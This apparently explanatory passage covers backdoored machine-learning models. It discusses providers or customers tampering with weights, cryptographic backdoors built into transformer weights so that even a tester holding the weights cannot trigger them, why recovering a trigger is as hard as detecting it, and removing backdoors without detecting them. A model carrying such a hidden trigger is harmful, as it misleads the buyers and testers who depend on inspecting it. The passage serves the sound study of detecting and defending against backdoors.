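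The proofs are more worrying for the provider's customers, who trust the provider to choose the random numbers and return a model it hasn't tampered with, just as the bank trusts its supplier.

Tinker falls between the two cases. Its customers control the training loop, so Kaneko's assumption that the rule enters only through the labels may not hold. Customers can also edit the downloaded weights before passing the model on. A buyer can't tell from the weights alone which kind of attacker, if any, produced the model.

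Someone who builds the weights directly doesn't need a trigger rule that a model can learn through training. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues that puts cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. The method aims to prevent even a tester who has the weights from triggering the behavior. Khilar points out that anyone who recovers a working trigger has also detected a backdoor, so if detection is impossible, trigger recovery is too.

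One remaining option is to remove backdoors without detecting them. Christiano and colleagues describe work by Goldwasser, Shafer and others showing how to do this efficiently when the correct behavior is close to a linear function or a polynomial. Language models are far from meeting that condition.
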